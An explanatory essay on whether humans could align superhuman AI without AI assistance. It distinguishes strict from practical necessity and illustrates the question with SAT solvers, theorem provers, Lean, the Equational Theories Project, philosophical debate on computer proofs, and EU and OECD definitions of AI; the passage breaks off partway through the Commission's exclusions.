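# What counts as AI assistance when judging whether humans aligned AI unaided

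## What is claimed when people say humans need AI to align superhuman AI?

Alignment is the part of AI research that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. An aligned system may still be unable to achieve those aims, and the aims themselves may be bad. Developers usually align today's language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. Superhuman AI is AI that outperforms the best people at most intellectual work, including AI research. Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, says in Transformer's 2026 article *No, alignment isn’t solved* that the field still does alignment "on easy mode" because its models are not really superhuman yet.

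Many researchers expect AI systems to do much of the remaining work. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, describe the plan from the UK's AI Security Institute, and are wary of it. Developers start with an AI agent they have reason to trust and use it alongside human researchers to study how to align the next, somewhat more capable agent. If the evidence looks good enough, they deploy the new agent, which then helps align its own successor. People do a smaller share of the research in each round.

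Such plans often rest on the claim that humans cannot align superhuman AI without AI assistance, which we can call the necessity claim. Strict necessity is the view that no amount of unaided human work would be enough. Practical necessity is the weaker view that unaided human work would not be enough with the time and people available.

W is the amount of unaided human work that the problem requires, and B is the amount that people can do before somebody builds superhuman AI. Practical necessity is the claim that W > B, and strict necessity is the claim that W is infinite. The strict claim implies the practical one because B is finite. The practical claim doesn't imply the strict one, since a problem might need two centuries of human thought and still be solvable without AI.

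The two claims also require different evidence. B depends on how many researchers there are, how well their efforts combine and how fast AI advances, so a long moratorium on AI development would enlarge B and could make the practical claim false. A moratorium could not make the strict claim false. Establishing that claim would require an argument about what human minds can find or understand at all.

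### Who claims what

The best-known statement of the case is OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment*, which announced a new team in July 2023 under Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and Leike. *Introducing Superalignment* argues that present methods work because people can judge what a model does. People will not be able to judge reliably what a much smarter system does, so the field needs new methods for such systems. Sutskever and Leike proposed to build an automated researcher of roughly human ability, scale up its work with vast amounts of computing power, and have it align superintelligence step by step. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then and gave it four years to solve the problem, but dissolved the team within a year.

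The premise about supervision does sound strict, since more time may not help someone understand an answer that is beyond her. But the premise is about people judging an AI system's behaviour, so it implies only that methods that rely on such judgments will fail. The announcement leaves open whether people could discover other methods by themselves. Sutskever and Leike's stated reason for wanting an automated researcher was scale, which bears on B.

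OpenAI's own research from that year makes the gap in the argument easier to see. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, began from the same worry; their example was a model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code, which no human could vet. They then tested whether a supervisor really has to be able to vet everything. As a stand-in for the human they took a small model, about as capable as GPT-2, trained it on correct answers and had it label fresh examples, mistakes and all. They trained GPT-4 on those flawed labels and compared it with a GPT-4 that they had trained on correct ones. Their measure was the "performance gap recovered":

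PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) ÷ (strong ceiling − weak)

Here "weak" is the small model's score, "weak-to-strong" is GPT-4's score after training on the small model's labels, and "strong ceiling" is GPT-4's score after training on correct labels. A value of 0 means the strong model does no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it does as well as it would with correct labels. On language tasks, plain training typically recovered about half the gap. Adding a training term that encourages the strong model to make confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%. Recovery was poor on the task closest to real alignment practice, predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. The team also warned that future models may imitate human errors more easily than GPT-4 imitated the small model's errors. These results give little reason for optimism about people supervising superhuman AI. Still, a supervisor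 can sometimes get better work from a system than the supervisor could produce, so the fact that people cannot check a system's output does not show that they cannot align it.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who now works at Anthropic, addresses the necessity claim more directly in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (April 2025). He uses the term "humans-only path" for trying to work out how to build an aligned superintelligence with human labour alone. He thinks the people on that path may well run out of time. The work could be large, and researchers may have to finish it very fast if AI starts to speed up AI research, but people are slow, scarce and less intelligent than advanced AI. He lists ways the world might manage without automating the research: the problem might turn out to be easy, superhuman AI might be a long way off, governments might hold AI development back for a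 long time, or technology might give us enhanced human researchers, for instance by emulating whole brains on computers. He would not rely on any of them. But a distant deadline or a long pause would only give humans more time, which would not be enough if AI help were strictly necessary, so his argument here must be the practical one.

He leaves the strict version open. He writes that people may be unable to figure out an aligned superintelligence directly, but able to build an AI that does alignment research safely at the level of the best human experts, and to get the rest of the way with its help. In a footnote he adds that if such an AI merely matched the experts and worked faster, it would be only a speed-up. It would have to be at least somewhat better than they are to offer a more fundamental advantage. A speed-up can meet a practical need for AI, but it has no bearing on strict necessity,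 because people could do the same work themselves given more time.

Carlsmith also doubts that anyone seriously planned on human labour alone. The older idea, as he recalls it, was that people would align a "seed AI", a system short of full superintelligence that would then keep its aims intact while it improved itself. In a sense, that is already automated alignment research. On his reading, much of the resistance to automation comes from people who think human researchers must get further by themselves before it is safe to use any AI. That is a disagreement about when AI help should start, and an effort that brings AI in late is still AI-assisted.

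Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, makes an almost purely practical claim. Quoted in Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* (May 2026), he describes AI companies' fear that humanity will get "left in the dust" once AI improves itself. "If progress speeds up," he says, "you don't have better options." His claim depends on that condition. The same article gives a rough idea of how small B is: around 100 people worked full-time on catastrophic risks from AI when OpenAI introduced GPT-1, and about six times as many by 2025. The reporter goes further than Greenblatt, writing that researchers and chief executives worry that no amount of human talent or effort will keep superhuman AI safe. Taken literally, this is a claim of strict necessity, but none of the people quoted argues for it. Leike compares the amount of work two tasks would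 take. Transformer reports his hope that building a model as good as people at alignment research, and more trustworthy at it, is "much easier" than aligning systems smarter than us.

Bowkis and colleagues come closest to giving a reason for strict necessity, though they offer it as a warning. They point out that methods for aligning superintelligence may rest on arguments people cannot follow, because the arguments use alien concepts or rules of thumb that an AI learned from vast amounts of data. If every workable method is like that, people will never find one alone. That is a large assumption, since an AI could find an incomprehensible method even though a comprehensible one exists. People also cannot catch mistakes in arguments they cannot follow, which is why the team counts this among the dangers of automation.

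Even if humans need AI to align superhuman AI, its help may not be enough. Joshua Clymer's *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do* sums up an objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky and John Wentworth as "garbage-in, garbage-out". They object that developers who don't know how to do alignment research themselves will train an AI that reproduces their own bad ideas. Someone can accept this objection and still think humans need AI's help. Carlsmith considers that position too, and the options he sees in that case are never building superintelligence or trying to enhance human researchers.

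Researchers on theory-first routes instead want people to complete a mathematical account of safe AI before anyone builds superhuman systems. Vanessa Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) proposes developing a general theory of intelligent agents that researchers could use to prove that a particular design is aligned. Kosoy is "fairly optimistic" that this programme leads to a solution, but finds it much harder to say whether the solution will arrive in time. In the terms used above, she thinks W is finite but does not know whether it exceeds B. She thinks B can grow because her programme contains many problems that people can work on in parallel, whereas Nate Soares, another alignment researcher, had argued that adding people to an existing alignment programme helps little. In *The Plan* (2025), a yearly account of his theoretical work, Wentworth says that he and his collaborators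 will need to hand some tasks to AI if superhuman AI is close. He still expects human understanding to remain the main bottleneck, since somebody has to tell real progress from "slop".

### When is a researcher working unaided?

So far "unaided" has gone undefined, and both camps use computers all day. Carlsmith comes closest to a rule when he says that people on the humans-only path may build many AI systems along the way but do all the core research labour themselves. Applying this rule requires deciding which labour is core.

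Suppose a theorist wants to prove that agents of a certain design never disable their own off switch, given some assumptions about how they learn. She comes up with the definitions and the strategy herself. One step of the proof requires checking a huge but finite number of cases. She encodes them in a single formula, built so that if the step failed in any case, some assignment of true and false to the variables would make the formula true. She gives the formula to a SAT solver, which runs overnight and reports that no such assignment exists. She then writes out the whole proof in Lean, a program that checks proofs, and has it check the solver's work too. Lean accepts the proof. Did she prove the result unaided?

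She would probably say yes, since every idea in it is hers. A critic could reply that no human has gone through the cases or ever will, and that without the solver she would have had no theorem. Both have the facts right, but they disagree about whether "unaided" refers to the ideas or to the labour. As Kosoy says of proofs in general, proving that a design is aligned reduces the problem to becoming confident in the assumptions. The theorist's two programs did not help her with that. If the assumptions are the hard part of alignment, the help she had was peripheral, however many cases the solver went through.

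In another version of this case, the only difference is that a language model suggested the strategy for the difficult step in a chat. She checked the suggestion, found it sound and carried on as before. The Lean file is identical, but most people would now say that she had help from AI.

Whether a claim such as practical necessity is true can depend on the definition of AI assistance. If work with solvers and proof assistants counts as unaided, people can do more unaided work before the deadline, and W > B becomes harder to defend. If using any program that searches for an answer counts as AI assistance, much ordinary computer-aided mathematics counts as assisted, and practical necessity becomes easier to defend but much less interesting.

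The claim that AI is strictly necessary allows people unlimited time, and with unlimited time the theorist could do the solver's search by hand, because each step is trivial. But a language model's output is also the result of arithmetic, which generations of clerks could do with pencils given enough years. A defender of strict necessity therefore has to explain why the clerks would be receiving AI assistance, even though no AI system is running, while the theorist would not. The explanation would have to involve where the method came from or whether anyone understands it, because speed doesn't matter when time is unlimited.

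Seven kinds of tool cover most of what a theorist in her position might reach for:

- A computer algebra system, such as Mathematica, manipulates formulas by exact rules: it factors, integrates and simplifies them.
- A SAT solver decides whether any assignment of true and false to a formula's variables makes the whole formula true.
- An automated theorem prover searches for a proof of a stated theorem by fixed logical rules.
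- A proof assistant, such as Lean, checks every step of a proof that somebody has written in its language.
- A narrow model is a system that its makers have trained by machine learning for one kind of task, such as predicting the shapes of proteins.
- A language model, which learns from very large amounts of text, answers questions and drafts arguments on almost any subject.
- A research agent is a language model that plans and carries out research steps by itself, using software tools.

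AI research agents already do some alignment work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a team built agents on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to correct known faults in other models, such as deception and flattery, one at a time. The agents were not allowed to pass on their own behaviour or that of a stronger model, so any gain had to come from the method they devised. Their best methods beat ideas from 28 human researchers, who had on average two and a half years' experience in AI safety and up to eight hours each to develop a single proposal. Giving the agents the human ideas as a starting point did not improve their results.

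The team complains that limits on human researchers' time are holding the field back. The experiment supports the practical claim to that extent, for faults that people already know how to describe. It offers very little support for the strict claim, because a proposal that someone develops in eight hours, with no second attempt, is poor evidence of what she could do in ten years.

Some of the seven tools can also use others. A research agent can call a SAT solver or write its proofs in Lean. Lean users can install an add-on that has a language model suggest the next line of a proof, so the theorist might have had help from a language model while believing she was using only Lean.

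## What do SAT solvers, theorem provers and proof assistants do, and what do they leave to people?

The theorist with the off-switch proof relied on a SAT solver to go through her cases and on Lean to check the result. We can better judge how much these programs helped her by seeing how they handle problems small enough to do by hand.

### A colouring puzzle

One puzzle is to colour each of the numbers from 1 to 5 red or blue so that whenever a + b = c, the three numbers do not all have the same colour. a and b may be equal, so 1 and 2 need different colours because 1 + 1 = 2.

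Suppose that 1 is red. Then every other colour follows:

- 1 + 1 = 2, so 2 must be blue.
- 2 + 2 = 4, so 4 must be red.
- 1 + 3 = 4, and 1 and 4 are both red, so 3 must be blue.
- 1 + 4 = 5, and 1 and 4 are both red, so 5 must be blue.
- 2 + 3 = 5, but 2, 3 and 5 are now all blue.

So 1 cannot be red. If 1 is blue, the same argument works with the colours swapped, so the puzzle has no solution. Without the number 5, it has a solution, with 1 and 4 in red and 2 and 3 in blue.

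A SAT solver cannot take the puzzle in this form. Somebody has to translate it into true-or-false variables, such as one for each number that is true if the number is red. Six equations hold among the numbers from 1 to 5, and each becomes two conditions, called clauses. One clause requires at least one of the equation's numbers to be red, and the other requires at least one to be blue. The solver has to find values that satisfy all twelve clauses or prove that none exist.

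SAT solvers usually use conflict-driven clause learning. When only one way to satisfy a clause remains, the solver takes it. This is called propagation, and it accounts for every step in the list above. When propagation can go no further, the solver branches by picking a variable and trying a value, as we did when we supposed that 1 was red. If it then reaches a clause it cannot satisfy, it works out which earlier settings caused the conflict and adds a new clause that rules out that combination. In the puzzle, the new clause is "1 is blue". Propagation alone then leads to another conflict, and because the solver has no choices left to undo, it reports that there is no solution.

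The puzzle is too small to show why the new clauses are useful. *Too much information* (Krüger, Lorenz and Wörz, 2022) works through a formula with ten variables. The solver sets x1 to true, and propagation makes x2 true and x5 false. It sets x3 to false, which makes x4 and x6 true. Then it sets x7 to true, which makes x8 true and x9 false. Now one clause requires x10 to be false and another requires it to be true. The solver traces the clash back and finds that x3 being false and x8 being true are enough to cause it, whatever the other variables are. So it adds the clause "x3 is true or x8 is false", returns to the point where it had just set x3 to false, and can immediately set x8 to false. The new clause rules out 256 of the 1,024 possible assignments, and half of those have x1 set to false, which the solver has not yet tried.

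The solver "learns" only in the sense that it accumulates clauses that follow from the formula it is solving. It does not train on examples. The learned clauses take time to process, so solvers regularly delete some of them. Krüger and colleagues found that adding random selections of learned clauses to the original formulas made the solver much slower on average for a surprising number of those formulas. Solver designers therefore depend on rules of thumb for which variable to try next and which clauses to keep. A bad rule can make the search too long to be practical, but it doesn't affect whether the answer is correct.

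### The same puzzle with five colours

With more colours, one can colour more numbers before getting stuck. Three colours are enough for the numbers up to 13, which people can work out by hand, and four are enough for the numbers up to 44, which Golomb and Baumert established by computer in 1965. Exoo found a five-colour colouring of the numbers up to 160 in 1994, but nobody knew whether five colours were enough for the numbers up to 161. Heule showed in *Schur Number Five* (2017) that they are not.

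The translation hardly changes. Each number now needs a variable for each colour, which makes 805 variables for the numbers up to 161. The clauses require that every number has a colour and that no equation has all three of its numbers in the same colour. A solver can find a colouring of the numbers up to 160 in less than a minute. Showing that none exists for the numbers up to 161 took just over 14 years of processor time, which Heule spread over a cluster and finished in under three days. He also counted the 2,447,113,088 colourings of the numbers up to 160, none of which can be extended to include 161.

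Heule contributed a good deal himself, but his work was about how to search and revealed nothing new about sums of whole numbers. He writes that running standard solvers on the formula was "a hopeless endeavor", and his first experiments with existing rules of thumb suggested that the search would take many decades of processor time. He devised a better rule for choosing the variable to branch on and split the problem into about ten million pieces that machines could solve separately. He also had to account for a symmetry that we took for granted when we said "with the colours swapped". The five colours can be rearranged in 120 ways, and a solver that isn't told these are equivalent will search through all of them. Heule added clauses that fix the order of the colours, and produced a separate proof that adding them was legitimate.

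A solver's answer can be believed because it can be checked. If the answer is yes, the solver can output the colouring, which anyone can check. If the answer is no, it has to output a record of its reasoning, which is called a certificate if a small, simple program can check it independently. Heule's certificate is a long list of clauses ending with an empty clause, which nothing can satisfy. The checker confirms that each clause is safe to add to the formula.

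For the two-colour puzzle, the certificate has just two lines: "1 is blue" and the empty clause. To check "1 is blue", the program supposes that 1 is red and follows the consequences until 2, 3 and 5 are all blue. To check the empty clause, it starts from "1 is blue" and again arrives at a conflict by propagation. The checker never has to choose anything, which is why it can be so much simpler than the solver. (Heule's format also permits steps that throw away some solutions, provided that at least one would survive if there were any. He needed such steps for the clauses about the order of the colours.)

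Heule's certificate takes up more than two petabytes, or two million gigabytes. He estimates that it is about ten times as large as the previous record, a 200-terabyte proof from 2016 about Pythagorean triples. Verifying that proof took about four years of processor time, according to *SAT Solvers and Computer Algebra Systems* (2019). Converting the new certificate into a form his checker could use took 20.5 processor years, and checking it took another 15.6. The checker has its own formal proof of correctness.

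Checking the answer did not take much less computation than finding it, although people often assume that it must. The check was still worth doing because it reduced what a sceptic has to take on trust. The solver is a large, heavily tuned program that Heule modified for this problem, and with a certificate nobody has to believe that he modified it correctly.

### How a theorem prover reaches a contradiction

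A SAT formula has finitely many variables, so in principle a solver could try every assignment. Most theorems are about infinitely many things, so they can't be proved by checking each case. An automated theorem prover instead assumes that the theorem is false and draws consequences until it reaches a contradiction.

Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025), in *The Equational Theories Project*, print a short proof that the prover Vampire found. It concerns an operation, written ◊, that combines any two elements of some collection into a third. The assumption is that for all x, y, z and w,

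y ◊ ((z ◊ w) ◊ (y ◊ x)) = x.

The goal is to show that for all x, y and u,

y ◊ (u ◊ (y ◊ x)) = x.

The two laws are the same except that the assumption has a product, z ◊ w, where the goal has an arbitrary element u. Vampire starts from the negation of the goal, which is that q ◊ (r ◊ (q ◊ p)) is not equal to p for some particular elements p, q and r. It then combines the assumption with itself. The assumption expresses any element x as a product, so z ◊ w can stand for any element, and the goal holds for all elements, including p, q and r. Substituting this into the negated goal gives the statement that p is not equal to p, a contradiction that completes the proof.

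The program did not need to single out the idea that every element is a product, which the argument seems to contain when explained this way. A prover of this type keeps a growing stock of statements and combines them using a few fixed rules. One rule derives "C or D" from "C or L" and "D or not L"; others replace equals by equals. Most of the resulting statements are useless, and the user can limit which ones the program keeps. Prover9, an older prover that the project also used, discards statements above roughly a certain length. If the limit is too low, the program can no longer reach the proof, and if it is too high, the program may generate too many irrelevant statements to find it.

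A prover is also not guaranteed to stop. Whether one law of this kind implies another is undecidable in general, so no program can settle every such question. If Vampire has found no proof after an hour, the implication may be false, or the proof may take longer to find.

The most famous success of this method is the solution of the Robbins problem. In the 1930s Herbert Robbins asked whether three equations are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Two of them make the order and grouping of a sum irrelevant, and the third is n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x, where n stands for "not". Neither Robbins nor Alfred Tarski, one of the leading logicians of the century, could settle the question, and it stayed open for some sixty years. In 1996 EQP, a prover written by William McCune at Argonne National Laboratory, found a proof after about eight days of searching.

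EQP built on a result by Steve Winker, who had shown that the answer would be yes if every algebra obeying the three equations contained a pair of elements with a certain simple property. EQP proved that such a pair always exists, and nobody had told the program how to prove it. People had failed for decades to find a proof, but EQP's, unlike Heule's certificate, is short enough for a person to read and check in an afternoon.

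### How a proof assistant checks a proof

Vampire is a complicated program and may contain bugs, so Bolan and colleagues translated its proofs into Lean, whose main function is to check proofs.

Lean's kernel checks proofs. In Lean, a proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B, so applying it to a proof of A gives a proof of B. The kernel confirms that the function accepts proofs of A, rather than of some statement that only looks like A. It checks the whole proof this way, down to axioms and previously accepted theorems, with no judgement and hardly any search.

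People would find it unbearable to write proofs at that level of detail, so they write in a more convenient language and call on tactics, which are small programs that look things up in Lean's library, simplify expressions and assemble parts of a proof. A tactic may be as elaborate as its programmer likes, and it may have bugs, but the kernel rejects any faulty step it produces. As with Heule's certificate, the complicated program doesn't have to be reliable because a simple one checks its work.

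The kernel is a program too, and Bolan and colleagues point out that bugs that let someone prove a false statement are rare but have occurred. Their project ran its proofs through a second checker as a precaution. It also banned a popular Lean command that is fast because it relies on Lean's compiler instead of the kernel.

The four-colour theorem is the classic case of a proof that needed such treatment. According to the theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by supposing that some maps need five colours and considering the smallest one. They listed more than a thousand small arrangements of countries and showed that this map must contain at least one of them. A computer then verified that one could replace each arrangement with something simpler, colour the resulting smaller map with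 four colours and turn that colouring into one for the original map. A smallest map that needs five colours therefore cannot exist. The computer's checks took more than a thousand hours, and nobody could repeat them by hand. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a proof in Coq, a proof assistant similar to Lean, starting from a shorter version of the argument that other mathematicians had found by then. He wrote the case-checking programs inside Coq and proved them correct, so readers no longer have to trust them separately.

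### Who did what in the Equational Theories Project

In September 2024 the mathematician Terence Tao launched the Equational Theories Project, in which more than fifty people, many of them strangers to each other, used all of these tools on one large problem. They studied laws like the two in the Vampire example. There are 4,694 different laws that use the operation ◊ at most four times, and the project set out to determine, for every pair of them, whether one implies the other, a total of 22,028,942 questions. By 14 April 2025 the participants had answered all of them.

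About 37% of the implications are true. Most of these follow from others, because if law A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. Only 10,657 needed a direct proof. People proved very few of those by hand, and automated provers could prove the whole set very quickly.

An implication between two laws is false if some operation obeys the first law and breaks the second. A computer tried every operation on sets of up to four elements. In 165 hours of processor time, 524 of these operations refuted more than 13.6 million implications, about 98% of all the false ones. The rest were harder, and participants devised many kinds of construction to refute them, often using a theorem prover to test whether a simplifying assumption would rule out a counterexample. Perhaps two dozen implications each needed their own delicate construction. The hardest took several months, and its proof is just over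 4,000 lines of Lean.

Language models contributed little. Participants used them to write code for the project's web pages and to complete lines of Lean. ChatGPT once suggested a set of rules for simplifying expressions under a particular law, and after participants verified them, the rules settled every question about what that law implies. On most hard cases, the models suggested nothing useful beyond what participants could already propose. A small neural network, trained on part of the answers, predicted the rest with 99.7% accuracy. At that rate, about 66,000 of the 22 million answers would be wrong, and the network produced no proofs.

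A project that started today would probably leave much less to its human participants than earlier projects did. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman, 2026) credits AI agents with an indispensable part in completing formal proofs of the prime number theorem and of results on sphere packing in higher dimensions, to which the agents contributed hundreds of thousands of lines of Lean. *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Moradifam, 2026) describes how, in May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's eighty-year-old conjecture about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians then checked the argument and wrote it up.

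The provers' role has changed less. *Lattice of 456 semigroup varieties from equations of order up to 4* (2026) takes up a question the project had left for later, about operations where the grouping of terms does not matter. It reuses the project's program for turning Vampire's proofs into Lean.

Lean was as useful for catching human errors as for catching software errors. Bolan and colleagues write that many of the informal proofs contained serious mistakes. In a master's thesis on his part in the project, Petracci describes building an infinite example to refute one of the implications. Formalizing the argument in Lean exposed errors in the written version, which people had believed.

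### Is a proof that nobody can read still a proof?

In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that if mathematicians call Appel and Haken's four-colour result a theorem, they have changed what they mean by "proof". He said they had always expected to be able to survey a proof, that is, to go through it and see for themselves that it works. No one can do this with the computer's part of the four-colour proof. We believe that part because we trust that the program was right and that the machine ran it properly, and we have the same sort of grounds for believing the result of an experiment.

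Tymoczko illustrated this with a story about mathematicians on Mars. One of them, Simon, is such a genius that his colleagues accept whatever he claims and write "Simon says" in their papers in place of reasoning. "By computer" looks much the same to a reader. He granted that we have better reasons to trust computers than the Martians have to trust Simon. But those reasons concern how reliable a device is, and a traditional proof was supposed to make such reasons unnecessary.

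Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying is how people find out whether something is a proof, and is not part of the definition of one. On his view, mathematicians who check proofs by machine have changed their method of checking but not their concept of proof. That same year, Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker questioned whether the traditional ideal had ever described real mathematics. Anyone who relies on a long hand calculation also relies on the empirical belief that whoever did it was competent and made no slips.

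Tyler Burge went further in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998), denying that relying on a machine makes one's knowledge empirical. When a colleague tells me a theorem, I need to hear her, but facts about my hearing are not my reason for believing the theorem. According to Burge, a person is entitled to accept what a rational source presents as true unless there is reason for doubt. He held that this entitlement can extend to computers, so somebody could know a theorem *a priori* through a machine proof that no human has surveyed.

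I find Teller's answer the most convincing on the word "proof". Burge's seems to fit mathematicians' practice less well. The participants in the Equational Theories Project knew that provers sometimes produce unsound arguments, so instead of trusting Vampire's results, they had it output its proofs and checked them in Lean. Certificates and kernels do not meet Tymoczko's demand, since nobody has yet surveyed the four-colour proof, but they greatly reduce what a reader has to believe about machines. Instead of the single-purpose programs she had to trust in 1976, she can now trust one small kernel that thousands of other people also use and have strong reason to test for flaws.

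A user cannot learn from a certificate why the result holds. Heule's two-petabyte proof shows that 161 is impossible, but not what is special about 160. Still, the steps in such a record are like those Moradifam describes in the four-colour proof, which are transparent in principle but too numerous for a person to verify. He contrasts this with a neural network that proposes a lemma through a process the user cannot interpret, even if that process is short.

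### The question, the encoding and the reading

None of these programs can check whether it has been given the right problem. *The Cardinality of Identifying Code Sets for Soccer Ball Graph* (2024) describes the standard way to prove a conjecture with a SAT solver, which is to write the conjecture's negation as a formula, have the solver show that nothing satisfies it, and have a verifier check the certificate. Anyone relying on the result has to be convinced that the formula captures the conjecture, that the program generating the formula has no mistakes, and that the verifier is correct. No formal method can guarantee that the formula captures the conjecture, because the conjecture starts out as an idea in a person's mind.

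In Heule's case the risk is tiny. About a dozen lines of code turn the colouring problem into clauses, and he left them unverified because anyone can read them. The risk was greater in the Equational Theories Project, which also asked which implications hold when the collection of elements is finite. Exactly one question of this type, together with its mirror image, is still open, and participants several times believed they had settled it. In a finite collection, multiplying on the right by a fixed element never gives the same result twice if and only if it reaches every element, and telling the prover this is useful. But if the user leaves out the words "for all" on each side of that statement, Prover9 applies them to the whole formula instead. The formula then asserts that right multiplication always has both properties, a far stronger claim that nobody had shown. Bolan and colleagues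 admit that mistakes of this kind gave them false proofs of their one open implication, although the prover had reasoned correctly from the formula they wrote.

Lean doesn't protect against this either. Its kernel checks a proof against its specification, the formal statement of what is to be proved. If that statement isn't what people meant to prove, the kernel can still accept the proof. Bolan and colleagues say that only human review can catch this mistake.

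Mistakes can also enter after Lean has checked the proofs. The project proved only about 600,000 implications and refutations in Lean and used ordinary scripts to derive the other 21 million from them. The day after the project reached its goal, Mario Carneiro reported in a chat (Carneiro, Tao and Kocsis, 2025) that one of these scripts had led him to a contradiction. It had combined a theorem that a certain law implies another with a theorem that it doesn't. Tao asked whether the script was confusing the finite case with the infinite one, and the theorems' names suggest that it was. Both theorems can be true, but the script had treated them as if they were about the same case.

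When a prover finds no proof, people have to decide what to make of that. While looking for an example to refute one difficult implication, participants wondered whether they could assume that the operation had an element that changes nothing, as zero does in addition. They ran Prover9 for twenty minutes and Vampire for nearly seventeen to see whether this assumption would make the example impossible. Neither program found a proof that it would. This didn't establish that the example was possible, but the participants took it as encouragement, kept the assumption and eventually built the example.

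People also have to choose the question. The organisers of the Equational Theories Project picked theirs because it suited the tools. It was made up of millions of separate problems in a simple language, many of them easy, and everyone agreed on what counted as an answer. Alignment has few questions like that so far. The theorist had to decide which formula stands for "the agent never disables its off switch". If her formula covers only the case in which the agent presses the switch itself, the solver and Lean will both accept a proof that doesn't rule out the agent cutting the wire.

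## Can the line be drawn by the kind of tool?

The simplest rule would count the theorist as unaided if none of the programs she used is AI. Anyone could apply it without reading her proof or knowing how she came up with it, as long as people agreed on which programs are AI. Computer scientists have changed their minds about that since they coined the term.

### From the Logic Theorist to "Level 0"

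Few computer scientists in 1956 would have hesitated to call the theorist's solver AI. That year, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon brought the Logic Theorist, a program they had developed with Cliff Shaw, to the Dartmouth College summer workshop that gave artificial intelligence its name. Historians often call the Logic Theorist the first AI program. It proved theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic. It worked backwards from a theorem, looking for an axiom or earlier theorem from which the goal would follow in one step, and treated whatever was still missing as a new goal. The possible chains of steps multiply very quickly, so it used rules of thumb to decide which ones to try. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the book's second chapter, one of them more neatly than Whitehead and Russell had.

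A few years later the logician Hao Wang wrote a program that proved more than two hundred of the book's theorems in the same branch of logic within minutes. It didn't need the Logic Theorist's rules of thumb because a mechanical procedure can settle every statement of that kind. Once people knew this, proving such theorems no longer looked like a sign of intelligence. This is an example of the AI effect, the tendency to stop calling a program AI once it works routinely and people understand how. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter credits the computer scientist Larry Tesler with the quip that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet.

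Vampire and Heule's solver are far more powerful than the Logic Theorist, but many of their users think of them as ordinary software. Specialists have kept some of the older usage. The main conferences on automated reasoning publish their proceedings in a series called *Lecture Notes in Artificial Intelligence*, and AI textbooks still have chapters on logical inference. Most other people now use "AI" to mean machine learning, and often just language models.

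Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Researcher*, a practical guide from the Zuse Institute Berlin, follow the newer usage. They distinguish five levels at which a mathematician or machine-learning researcher can bring AI into her work:

- Level 0, Classical: she uses typesetting programs, mathematical software such as Mathematica, and programming tools such as Python and PyTorch, but no AI.
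- Level 1, Consultant: she asks a chatbot to explain a concept, search the literature or find the gap in a proof.
- Level 2, Typist: a plug-in in her editor writes code or text for her to review, but doesn't run anything.
- Level 3, Collaborator: an agent carries out a task that she describes, runs the code and corrects its own mistakes, then waits for the next task.
- Level 4, Research Associate: an agent works through a research plan for hours or days, while she steers it and audits the results.

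The description of Level 0 doesn't mention SAT solvers or provers, but it covers all traditional computational tools, so they presumably belong there. It does list PyTorch, which is more surprising because PyTorch is a library for building and training neural networks. A researcher could train a network in PyTorch, get her main result from it and still be at Level 0, so "no AI" at that level means no language models. This isn't a problem in a guide meant to help scientists decide how to use chatbots and agents, and Zimmer and colleagues expect one project to mix several levels.

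A definition based on common usage would make the necessity claim unstable. If people in 2050 thought of today's language models as we think of Mathematica, research that we now call AI-assisted would count as unaided. The necessity claim could then turn from true to false without any change in what people can do or in how hard alignment is. Usage has already shifted in this way, since someone using the vocabulary of 1956 would conclude that Heule needed AI to settle the five-colour problem.

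### What the law counts as AI

Legislators need a formal definition of "AI", and many have borrowed one from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. In the 2019 version, an AI system makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of human-defined objectives. Under the 2023 revision, the objectives may be explicit or implicit, and the system has to infer from its input how to generate its outputs.

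Article 3(1) of the EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, uses almost the same words. It requires some degree of autonomy but makes adaptiveness optional, saying only that a system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Whether a system counts as AI therefore depends mostly on whether it "infers". Recital 12, which explains the definition in the Act's preamble, lists two families of techniques that allow a system to infer: machine learning, and "logic- and knowledge-based approaches", which draw conclusions from knowledge that people have encoded or from a symbolic representation of the task. But the recital excludes systems that carry out operations automatically using rules defined only by people.

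A SAT solver fits both descriptions. Heule's formula is a symbolic representation of the colouring problem, and the solver infers from it that no colouring exists. It also follows rules that people wrote.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (draft February 2025, further edition July 2025) are the official attempt to settle such cases, though they don't bind the courts. Their examples of logic- and knowledge-based approaches include "inference and deductive engines", symbolic reasoning, expert systems, and search and optimisation methods. An automated theorem prover is a deductive engine, and a SAT solver both searches and deduces, so both seem to count as AI. They would also pass the autonomy test, which requires only some independence. A system passes even if a person enters the input by hand, as long as the system then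 works out an output itself.

The Commission also describes several kinds of system that fall outside the definition:

- Systems for improving mathematical optimisation. These include established methods such as linear regression, and also machine-learning models that merely speed up an established method or a physics simulation.
- Basic data processing, such as sorting a database, calculating an average in a spreadsheet or drawing a chart of sales.
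- Classical heuristics, such as a chess program that looks ahead through the possible moves and scores each position by rules that its programmers wrote.
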